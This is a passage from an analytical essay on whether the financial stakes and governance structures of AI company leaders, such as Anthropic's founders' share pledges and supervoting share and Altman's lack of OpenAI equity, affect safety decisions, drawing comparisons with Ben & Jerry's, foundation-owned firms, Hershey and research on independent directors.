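They also cannot give quickly. An agreement made for the IPO restricts sales of their shares for up to a year from 18 November 2026, although they may be able to sell some after about six months. Amodei has started giving. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that 4.6 million of the shares listed under his name are in donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for later gifts to charity. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them. They make up slightly less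 than 2% of his total.

The seven founders held about 1.69 billion shares before the IPO, roughly 10% of the company. At the IPO price of $83, the four-fifths they pledged comes to $112 billion, the figure Pollard (2026) gave in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The remaining fifth would be worth $28 billion, or about $4 billion each. The table uses the IPO price and ignores any shares the founders sold in the offering.

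| Leader | Direct stake in own company | Loss if the company's value falls 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | None | None |
| Greg Brockman | Nearly $30 billion | Nearly $1.5 billion |
| An Anthropic founder, before giving | About $20 billion | About $1 billion |
| The same founder, after giving 80% | About $4 billion | About $200 million |

So even a founder who keeps the promise in full will have far more money at stake than most directors. In the earlier example, blocking a release cost the company $10 billion. A founder with 1.4% of the company would lose $140 million, or $28 million after giving away 80% of that stake. The pledge greatly reduces the temptation to release a hazardous model, but a good deal of it remains.

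Pledging shares to charity may also weaken a founder's financial incentives less than it seems to. If she cares about the causes she has chosen, she will want the donated shares to be worth as much as possible, at least until the charity sells them, which gives her a stake similar to the institutional stake of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. If she values a charity's dollar as much as her own, the pledge does not change her incentives. Asking charities to sell donated shares promptly would help by shortening the time she has a stake in their price.

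### One share with 50.1% of the votes

In an ordinary company, shareholders who give away their shares lose the votes that come with them. Anthropic separated voting power from financial stake with the founders' Class F share, which pays nothing but carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. Ahead of the IPO, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the share was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders' pressure.

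The founders decide how to vote the share. If no majority of them agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares, which leaves the decision to public shareholders. A founder keeps a say by retaining only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the IPO. That is about 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the IPO price.

Once the founders have given away 80%, they will own around 2% of Anthropic and still control a majority of the general vote. If they reduced their stake to the minimum, they would own about 0.2%. The danger, as in Jensen and Meckling's carpet example, is that founders with a smaller stake lose less when they waste the company's money. Founders who own 10% lose 10 cents of each wasted dollar, while those who own 2% lose two cents. Anthropic's founders could spend the company's money on favourite projects or keep a failing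 colleague in office and lose little themselves.

The arrangement is meant to make it easier for founders to make sacrifices for the company's mission. The less of the company they own, the less they lose by turning down revenue for the sake of safety, and outside investors cannot vote them out for doing so. This freedom also protects their bad decisions. The remaining check is the trust's right to elect a majority of the board, which the founders might be able to override with their employees' help.

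Investors can take some comfort from evidence on other companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock, usually so that founders could keep control. Since 1980, these companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors may accept shares with weak votes only from companies they already expect to do well. Share returns are also a poor measure of whether a founder would hold back a dangerous product.

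### Chief executives on one dollar a year

Research on leaders who give up pay partly tests whether visible sacrifice is a good sign. In *Why Do Some CEOs Work for a One-Dollar Salary?*, Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang (2011) studied chief executives of American public companies who took a salary of a dollar or less between 1992 and 2005. They found 100 apparent cases, but company filings showed that many of the executives had served less than a year or were paid in another way, which left 50 genuine cases. They compared these with 246 companies in the same industries and years.

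They tested three explanations. A tiny salary might tie the executive's rewards more closely to the shareholders', it might signal that an able executive was willing to bet on the company, or it might be camouflage that a powerful executive used to deflect criticism. The results favoured camouflage:

| | One-dollar chief executives | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| On the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans | About 30% | Under 5% |
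| Average share of the company owned | 10.1% | 3.2% |
| Companies with an independent pay committee | 34% | 67% |

The one-dollar executives made up for their lost salaries with shares and options, so their total pay was about the same as their peers'. Over the next three years their companies' shares lagged the comparison group by nearly 1% a month. The later version, *One dollar CEOs* (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2019), reports that total pay was higher than at peer companies. The poor returns were concentrated among firms that were not restructuring and those with entrenched or overconfident chief executives.

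Other researchers judge one-dollar salaries more favorably. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Making Sense of One Dollar CEO Salaries* (2015) describes how Hamm, Jung and Wang sorted 93 cases from 1993 to 2011 by the companies' stated reasons. When the company was in trouble, the executive's bonuses and share awards fell too, so the sacrifice was real, though it may also have kept the executive in the job about a year and a half longer. When the company wanted to align the executive's interests with shareholders', later returns were generally good. Danielova and Liao (2024), in *The curious case of one-dollar CEO salaries*, likewise found that share prices rose when companies announced a one-dollar salary for that reason. With so few cases, the overall result probably depends on which companies a researcher includes. None of these studies can show that the salary caused what followed, because executives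 chose it themselves.

The findings apply only partly to AI companies. The one-dollar executives gave up salary and kept their equity, the reverse of what Altman did, and the studies measure returns to shareholders, not safety. But the findings suggest looking at everything a leader owns, not just what he has given up. When John Mackey of Whole Foods cut his salary to a dollar, he said he had "enough money" and wanted to do good. Altman said much the same in 2023. Both statements may have been sincere. Carl Yankowski, who ran the handheld computer maker Palm, was franker and called the one-dollar salary "good personal marketing".

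### The motives that remain

Altman told the 2023 audience that he still drew "a lot of selfish benefit" from his job at OpenAI without owning shares, and mentioned having impact, being in the room for interesting conversations and leading an interesting life. Paul Graham, his mentor at Y Combinator, gave two possible reasons why Altman would work on something that would not make him richer: he probably had enough money, and "he likes power".

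Years earlier, two of Altman's co-founders, Brockman and Sutskever, had asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it affected his political goals, according to a message shown at the trial and described by The Mendocino Voice. Altman testified that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. Power and reputation could make a leader careful, since a disaster would destroy both, but he also gains them by reaching a breakthrough first. Shares have a price, so outsiders can estimate how strongly they influence a leader, and he can sell them, which he can't do with ambition.

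Sincere belief can also push founders to race. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up its own AI research and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that the company will not slow down alone and that it wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. Founders who think the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead would still have a reason to keep racing even if they gave away all their shares.

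The sacrifices a leader makes are better evidence of his priorities than what he owns. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it wanted to put safety first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). When *Vanity Fair* asked him about the share price dropping, he answered, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). One would hope to hear this from a chief executive without shares, and delaying an IPO may be harder for colleagues who are waiting to sell theirs.

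Chang (2026) observed in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that going public would expose OpenAI's dealings with related companies and Altman's personal investments to closer scrutiny, so the delay also postpones some unwelcome attention. There is no evidence that Altman delayed for that reason. But a full public filing would let outsiders check his account of his conflicts of interest, and until OpenAI publishes one, they have to rely largely on what Musk's lawyers brought out in court.

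## Ben and Jerry's, and companies owned by foundations

Other companies let people without shares overrule investors before OpenAI and Anthropic did. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's adopted a similar arrangement in 2000, which lasted two decades without open conflict and then broke down in a dispute over sales in Israeli-controlled territory. Foundations have controlled other companies, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for much longer and with less trouble. But those foundations depend on the companies' profits and seldom have to ask for a sacrifice.

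### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it partly for social causes, such as livable wages and sustainable farming. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board, which *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs from the contracts.

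Ben & Jerry's board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, and the other nine belonged to independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. According to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026), a director could also become ineligible, for instance by publicly disparaging the parent company.

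| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| The company's "historical social mission" | Mainly the independent directors, working with the chief executive |
| Uses of the brand name, including licences | The chief executive, but the board could block a use that damaged the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |
| The chief executive's appointment | Unilever, after consulting the board |
| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever |

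Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's shares, so the independent directors had no direct stake in the company. They did receive fees, and later complained in court that Unilever had stopped paying them.

For 20 years the two sides kept their disagreements private. The directors say that in 2008 they talked Unilever out of closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, a closure they thought would devastate the local economy. At times they considered suing but did not.

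### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s. He sold it in Israel and in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. From about 2014, campaigners pressed the board to stop sales in that territory. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became chair in 2018 and took up the issue.

In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022. It said that selling in the territory was inconsistent with its values but it would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added the promise to stay against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. The promise was hard to keep because Israeli law forbids companies from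 refusing customers based on where they are.

More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of its shares. Unilever faced lawsuits in Israel and the United States. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott, joined its board a year after the announcement.

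By then Unilever had already undone the decision. In June 2022, to settle a lawsuit Zinger had filed, it gave him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The settlement made him the owner of the business, whereas before the directors acted he had needed Ben and Jerry's consent to renew his licence.

The directors sued Unilever a few days later. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and the next year it agreed to pay $2 million annually for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or support the farmers. The two sides soon disagreed over who should get the money. An arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and the directors sued again in November 2024. They also accused Unilever of censoring statements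 about Gaza, which it denied.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. As it took over, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This ended the terms of Mittal and two colleagues. Magnum also told directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned instead. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), six of the board's eight members had gone by late January, and the other two had ties to Magnum or Unilever.

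Magnum says it removed nobody, because the directors had become ineligible under the rules. It also accuses Mittal of misconduct. She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation, and says they have vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

The company's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, plans to close at the end of 2026. It received about $5 million a year until Unilever cut off the money in 2025 during a dispute about an audit. Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026) reports that the audit found weak financial controls and governance, which the charity disputes. Magnum ordered the charity out of its offices in July 2026.

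In August, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The contract gave the board authority over the mission, but the judge held that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf.

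Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Mirza (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* that they have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice. Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that Cohen argues the company added them improperly. The new directors may be independent-minded, but their predecessors did not control the process that appointed them.

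### Fried and Reiter's argument

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can reward directors for raising profits, but it has no comparable way to reward them for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit well enough. If investors cannot replace the guardians either, nothing stops these "agents without principals", as Fried and Reiter call them, from making an expensive mistake.

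They reserve the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will both harm investors and defeat their own mission. A guardian who costs investors money while advancing the mission may only be doing her job. But Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever a great deal, and the ice cream stayed on sale in the places where they wanted sales to end. On this account, OpenAI's directors endangered the company in 2023 and ended up with Altman still in charge and some of the most safety-minded researchers gone.

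Their remedy is a power of removal, which they call a kill switch. When they wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could end its trust, but the company has since rewritten those rules. Fried told Gioino that if investors really disliked the guardians' plans, "I expect the guardians will back off". He and Reiter think the switch would rarely protect profits at humanity's expense, because investors would not want to use it when humanity was truly at risk and would fear public criticism for using it.

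Fried discloses in the paper that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes. His involvement does not make the paper wrong, but its account of the Israeli episode is noticeably more critical of Mittal than of Unilever.

### Testing it

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission could clash sharply with profit. In two of them, the arrangement broke down publicly. Fried and Reiter admit that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. With so few cases, it matters a lot whether each breakdown happened for the reason they give.

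The harm to Unilever's investors is real but hard to measure. Around the time of the announcement, its market value of about $150 billion fell by almost $10 billion. Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and Fried and Reiter cite a headline blaming rising commodity prices. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but that period includes Unilever's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. The states' pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, less than 1% of the company. The spin-off is weak evidence too, since Unilever also parted with Magnum, Breyers and Wall's, which had no troublesome directors.

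Some investors even seem to want the independent board back. *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (BakeryandSnacks, 2026) reports that a group of Magnum shareholders asked how the company would preserve the board's independence, because they feared the conflict would damage the brand. So far customers have not left. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that Ben & Jerry's sales grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026 and exceed $1 billion a year.

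The damage to the mission is clearer, though partial. The directors failed to get the ice cream out of the territory, which was a serious defeat if that was their aim. But Zinger did not receive the English trademarks, and the directors won promises worth at least $25 million over ten years, most of it for Palestinian farmers. At least on paper, they partly succeeded in supporting Palestinians.

They failed because Unilever controlled the company's contracts and staff. They could object to a licence, but Unilever could give Zinger the business before they could get a court to stop it. With a firm veto over the transfer, they might have got what they wanted, which would have hurt Unilever even more. The episode supports Fried and Reiter's warning to investors better than their claim that guardians with too much freedom undermine their own mission. A guardian can also undermine her mission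 by starting a fight she lacks the power to win. OpenAI's directors made a similar mistake in 2023, when they had full legal control but no allies.

The directors were also less secure than the phrase "fully insulated" suggests. A new parent company removed them within about two months with only a bylaw change and a code of conduct. Fried and Reiter reply that a court may yet find this unlawful, and that for more than four years everyone had behaved as if the directors could not be removed. That is a fair answer about their behaviour, but if the move stands, the power to remove the directors existed all along and restrained no one because nobody knew about it.

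### Would a removable guardian hold firm?

A publicly known removal power should prevent some foolish decisions, but it could also prevent wise ones if investors can't tell the difference. Fried and Reiter assume that investors will recognise a real danger to humanity. But guardians exist for cases where the danger is uncertain, a release would make a lot of money, and people disagree. Self-serving bias may lead investors there to judge the danger smaller than a disinterested person would.

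Suppose, using invented figures, that over many years guardians want to block 20 releases and are right about 4 and wrong about 16. Investors threaten to remove them over all 16 mistakes, and also over 3 of the 4 real hazards because the evidence looks weak to people who would lose money. If the guardians always back down, the removal power prevents 16 needless delays and allows 3 hazardous releases. This is worthwhile only if a hazardous release does less than about five times as much harm as a needless delay.

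That is probably true for an ice cream company, because its guardians' mistakes can do more harm than anything they are likely to prevent. But at an AI company, a single missed hazard could be far worse than many delays. Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and say they do not know whether guardians without a switch are good for society, so their case is strongest as advice to investors.

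A company could also give the removal power to someone with no money at stake, such as a court or a public official. This has problems too, as Hershey's history shows.

### What research on foundation-owned companies finds

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business, usually because a founder gave it the shares, and its board members have no personal claim on the profits. Such foundations are common in Denmark, where they control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. If Adam Smith was right that people watch over other people's money less carefully than their own, these companies ought to be badly run.

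Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and others have found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as those with ordinary investors. Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, the legal scholar who proposed the contract-failure theory of nonprofits, studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They rated each on "managerial distance", roughly how separate the foundation's board was from the company's management, and found that companies with more distance performed better.

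Hansmann and Thomsen think distance lets a foundation's board judge managers objectively, as a good outside owner would. Performance could also affect distance, since a foundation may leave a thriving company alone and get closely involved in a struggling one. Still, the finding suggests that people with no claim on the profits can supervise a business well if they keep some distance from those who run it.

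*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared the time horizons of Danish foundation-owned companies with those of other companies. Foundations kept their holdings for longer, and their companies borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer. Some of these results could be good or bad. For example, a board that seldom replaces managers may be patient or inattentive.

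Advocates of foundation ownership often say that foundation-owned companies are about six times as likely as others to last 40 years. Much of this gap could come from selection, because founders rarely leave a failing company to a foundation. Suppose that of 100 new companies, 25 last 20 years and 10 last 40. A company handed to a foundation after 20 years is already one of the 25. Even if ownership made no difference, it would have a 40% chance of reaching 40 years, four times the chance of a new company. Researchers can compare companies of the same age, size and industry, but they cannot easily adjust for a founder's private knowledge that her company is sound.

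The studies also come mostly from Denmark, where the state supervises these foundations and the law requires company directors to protect the company's value. The studies measure profit and how long companies survive, so they provide little evidence about whether a foundation would give up profit to benefit the public.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its independent directors

In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed that an owner with no private shareholders can act forcefully. It holds about three-quarters of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but a much smaller share of the capital. The company had lost US market share to Eli Lilly, and its stock price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak.

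The company's board proposed adding some new members and keeping some current ones for continuity. The foundation wanted a more thorough change. When the two could not agree, the chairman, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced they would step down. At a special meeting in November, the foundation used its votes to install its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chairman of the company.

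This foundation was active, and it had expertise because Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk for 16 years. Its action also went far more smoothly than OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, and no mass walkout followed. The foundation had an uncontested majority of the votes and gave shareholders more than three weeks' notice. Most importantly, it was trying to make the company more successful, so staff and investors who disliked its methods could still share its goal.

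The foundation had a large institutional stake, and its chairman, as a former chief executive, may well own shares himself. We can therefore learn little from the episode about overseers who have no financial reason to care. The episode also reduced the managerial distance that Hansmann and Thomsen found valuable. The same man now leads both the foundation and the company's board, and the independent directors who might have challenged him have gone. Outside shareholders who thought the foundation was wrong lacked the votes to stop it.

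### Hershey and the sale that never happened

A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, with about 80% of the votes but only a minority of the shares. The trust supports a boarding school for children from poor families. Its board chooses its own members and uses the trust's votes to elect all the company's directors. In July 2002 news broke that the trustees planned to sell the company to spread their risk, because more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey shares.

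People in the town of Hershey, which depended on the company, were furious. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, won a court order halting the sale. In September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley, and abandoned the plan to sell.

Klick and Sitkoff, in a 2008 study that Fried and Reiter cite, used the share price to estimate what blocking the sale cost. The price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65 once the trustees gave up. After adjusting for wider market movements, they put the loss to all shareholders at about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million to the trust. They conclude that the attorney general hurt the children he was supposed to protect.

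The estimate covers what shareholders lost, and a fair judgement would also count the jobs and local institutions that a buyer might have eliminated. But it wasn't the attorney general's job to protect the town's employers at the school's expense, and he had votes at stake. Giving a public official power over guardians makes the guardians more accountable, but doesn't guarantee that the official will care about the mission.

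Later disputes concerned the trustees themselves. Some also held paid seats on the boards of companies that the trust controlled, which gave them a personal reason to stay on good terms with the colleagues who made those appointments. The attorney general's office investigated the roughly $12 million purchase of a loss-making golf course that local businesspeople had invested in. That inquiry ended in 2013 with new rules on conflicts of interest and pay. After further complaints, a second agreement in 2016 limited trustees' terms and required long-serving members to leave. The trustees could benefit from the job without a share of the profits, and public oversight took years to curb them.

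### Can these companies reassure anyone about AI?

Fried and Reiter sharply distinguish Hershey and Novo Nordisk from their three cases. The Hershey Trust needs dividends to run its school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs them for medical research and other grants, so trustees who cut profits would have less money for their own cause. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, may require it to stop a product that would sell well. Hershey's directors must also put stockholders first, while OpenAI's must ignore stockholders' returns on safety questions.

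Fried and Reiter's distinction is sound, but less clear-cut than they suggest. They describe the Hershey trustees' only duty as funding the school, yet a court stopped those trustees from doing what shareholders thought most profitable. The OpenAI Foundation now has some of the Hershey Trust's motives, since its grants depend on the value of its OpenAI shares. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this could make its directors less willing to sacrifice profit. If so, OpenAI may become as stable as a Danish foundation-owned company partly because the directors stop demanding anything that investors would resist.

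Anthropic's trust has no such holding, so it is closer to Ben & Jerry's than to Novo Nordisk. The Danish research suggests that people can oversee a company diligently without sharing in its profits, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's trustees would win a dispute with people who do.

A company's long life is also not good evidence that it has kept its mission. Ben & Jerry's is thriving 26 years after its sale, but the directors who guarded its mission are out and its charity is preparing to close. Long life is partly evidence of success for the Novo Nordisk Foundation, because its first stated purpose is to give its company a stable basis for business and research. But an AI company's mission could one day require it to stop selling its most profitable model, and a company that refused might well outlast one that complied.

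## Independent directors at public companies, banks and Boeing

Most large American companies have no controlling owner who could replace the board at a single meeting, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did. Their scattered shareholders rely on independent directors, and economists have studied for decades whether such directors help. But the research mostly tests the effect of independence, not of having no financial stake. Under stock exchange rules, recent employees, their close relatives and people whose firms do business with the company don't count as independent, but shareholders can. Most of the studies also measure profits and share prices, which can rise while a company's products become more dangerous.

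### Independence and performance

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) was the first large, long-term study of whether companies with more independent boards perform better. Bhagat and Black scored the boards of large American companies by subtracting the proportion of insiders from the proportion of independent directors. Companies with higher scores did no better than the rest. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but there was no evidence that this helped them.

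If struggling companies add outside directors, independent boards will be associated with poor performance even if they do some good. To separate cause from effect, a researcher needs companies that changed their boards for reasons unrelated to their performance.

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required a listed company's audit committee to consist entirely of independent directors. The stock exchanges then required most of the board to be independent. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used these rules as an experiment in *When are outside directors effective?* Companies that already complied in 2000 could leave their boards alone, while the others had to add outsiders however well they were performing. They estimated how much of each board's change came from having fallen short of the rules, and compared only that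 part with the company's later profits, share returns and market value.

They also used stock analysts' earnings forecasts to estimate how hard each company was for an outsider to understand. A company counted as easy to understand if many analysts followed it, their forecasts agreed, and the forecasts proved accurate. Adding outside directors improved performance at companies that were easy to understand and worsened it at those that were hard to understand. A study that lumps all companies together can therefore find no effect, as Bhagat and Black did, even if directors matter a great deal.

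This method works only if falling short of the rules in 2000 affected later performance through the board alone. The 2002 law also imposed new accounting controls, which may have cost some companies more than others. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes a useful check. Its placebo group is companies that met the new rules without replacing anyone, because the legal definition of independence let them relabel existing directors. If performance changed as much at these companies as at those that brought in new directors, the new directors can't be the reason. The study uses this comparison to question whether boards were as captured before the law as reformers assumed.

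Bhagat and Bolton (2013), in *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, found that more independent boards went with worse operating performance before 2002 and better performance afterwards. For 2000 to 2005, the years that Duchin and colleagues studied, they also found no overall relation, and they suggest that the earlier and later effects cancelled out. This explanation is compatible with the one about information. When they added a similar index of how hard information is to get, their own results held, and better governance went with better performance where information was easy to get.

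They also report evidence that companies spending heavily on research benefit from having fewer independent directors. Few businesses are more research-intensive than an AI lab, so a board of outsiders might well reduce the lab's profits. This evidence doesn't settle whether such a board would also make the lab less safe, because analysts forecast earnings, and a company can have predictable earnings and a safety record that nobody outside understands.

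The reason outsiders do harm at opaque companies probably does apply to safety. A poorly informed director may approve a hazard she never looked for, as in the earlier numerical example, or intervene on thin evidence, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

### Directors with more of their own money at stake

Bhagat and Bolton propose judging a board by the dollar value of the shares its members own, which they consider simpler and less prone to error than the usual indices of good governance. They use the median director's holding so that one billionaire on the board does not distort the figure. Dollars are a sensible unit because 0.01% of a giant company may be most of a director's savings. They found that larger holdings were associated with better company performance, particularly where information was easy to get.

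This is some of the most direct evidence for agency theory's claim that people watch more carefully when their own money is involved. But a successful company's share price rises, which makes its directors' holdings more valuable even if the directors do nothing. Bhagat and Bolton tried to remove this effect by predicting ownership from other features of the board, such as how many of its members were chief executives. Successful companies may recruit chief executives to their boards more easily, however, so these predictions may still partly reflect success. A change in the law is a cleaner test because companies don't choose it.

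The study also cannot show how share ownership affects safety. It measured operating performance, so if a director's shares led her to approve a profitable product that harmed strangers, the approval would count in her favour.

### Friends, appointees and favourite charities

The conventional definition of independence rules out financial and family ties to the chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, added social ties, such as having attended the same university or served in the same branch of the military. By the conventional test, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. Compared with boards that passed only the conventional test, boards that passed both paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to results and were more likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly.

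Being chosen by the chief executive may matter as much as friendship. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call a director co-opted if she joined the board after the current chief executive took office. In their American sample from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47% of a board's members were co-opted. When the co-opted proportion rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between boards, the effect of poor performance on the chief executive's chance of dismissal shrank by about two-thirds. For example, a bad year that would otherwise have raised that chance by three percentage points would raise it by only one.

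Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more, though their pay was no more closely tied to results, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment. Coles and colleagues interpret this spending as a sign that nobody was restraining executives who wanted to run bigger companies. The usual measure of board independence explained little of this. Directors who were both independent and already on the board when the chief executive arrived seemed to monitor effectively, but they made up only about 35% of the average board.

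Some of the measurements are rough. Companies often present a dismissal as a retirement, so the researchers counted any departure before age 60 as forced. Co-option also rises automatically the longer a chief executive stays, and those who stay longest may deserve to. The results held when the researchers removed the effect of tenure.

They also held up in a test based on the 2002 reforms, which were meant to weaken chief executives' hold on their boards. Companies with too few independent directors had to appoint new ones, and the sitting chief executive usually had some say in the choice. As a result, many chief executives gained a group of directors appointed during their own tenure.

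Later studies describe other ways companies adapted. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that companies replaced insiders with outsiders who had ties to the chief executive. *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?* (Kim and Lu, 2016) found that after the rules forced boards to become more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their senior executives, partly by appointing people they already knew. This did not happen at companies where the chief executive gained friends on the board, so chief executives seem to want allies in one place or the other. Closer ties among executives went with better performance at companies that outsiders found hard to understand. But directors who depend on those executives for information may be less likely to hear dissenting views.

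*How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that co-option has also become more common since 2002 and links it to stronger takeover defences. Those defences remove the threat of takeover, which Fama and Jensen's account of directors' reputations relied on.

The date of a director's appointment is only a proxy for who chose the director. It is misleading at Anthropic, where this definition counts every outside director as co-opted because Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began, even though the trust, not Amodei, elects most of them. It works better at OpenAI, where the chairman got his seat through the deal that brought Altman back.

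A company can also win over a director without paying her. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* found that chief executives received more excess pay when the company gave to charities linked to independent directors on the committee that set their pay. The directors may have been grateful, or generous companies may pay everyone more. Either way, the finding makes it more worrying that some of Anthropic's trustees run organisations that could apply for grants from the company's new Public Benefit Fund.

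### Banks in the financial crisis

Banks are a better test of how boards handle danger, because a failing bank hurts creditors, taxpayers and other banks as well as its owners. *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) studied 296 large banks, brokerages and insurers in 30 countries. It compared their share returns from January 2007 to September 2008, just before the biggest government rescues. The average American firm in the sample lost 32% of its market value. Within each country, firms with more independent boards lost more.

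This apparently bad result for independent directors may be explained by share sales. Firms with more independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis by selling shares, and among firms that raised none, the relation between independence and returns disappeared. Independent directors don't appear to have encouraged managers to gamble during the boom, since before the crisis firms with more of them had neither a higher estimated risk of default nor more volatile share prices.

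Raising money to make a bank safer can hurt its shareholders. Suppose a bank owes its creditors $88 billion, and its assets have an 80% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 20% chance of being worth $84 billion. In the bad case the bank fails, and its creditors lose $4 billion. Now suppose it sells $5 billion of new shares at a fair price and keeps the cash.

| | No new capital | $5 billion of new capital |
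|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bank fails | 20% | 0% |
| What creditors can expect | $87.2 billion | $88 billion |
| What the original shareholders can expect | $9.6 billion | $8.8 billion |

The new investors pay $5 billion for shares worth $5 billion, so they break even. The original shareholders lose $0.8 billion and the creditors gain it, because shareholders would now bear the whole loss if things went badly. Without the new capital, creditors would have borne $4 billion of that loss. A director who thinks only about the share price would therefore put off raising capital and hope that things go well.

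Market prices fit this account. Erkens and colleagues found that when firms announced new share issues, their shares fell by about 2% relative to the market, and the annual cost of insuring their debt against default fell by about 0.04 percentage points, or roughly $4,000 per $10 million of debt. Investors apparently thought the firms had become safer and the shares less valuable.

The evidence that raising capital saved firms is weaker. Firms that raised capital were less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis than similar firms that didn't, though the statistical support is modest. Their shares did no better afterwards, perhaps because governments also rescued firms that hadn't raised capital. The study found that firms with more independent directors issued more shares, but it can't show that those directors demanded the new shares. Those firms had also reported larger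 losses, which can force a bank to find capital, but the relation between independence and share issues remained when the researchers took the losses into account.

Fernandes, Farinha and colleagues likewise found that among 72 listed European banks, those with more independent boards had worse returns during the crisis. An earlier draft of *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* found that firms with more independent boards were more likely to replace their chief executives after large losses.

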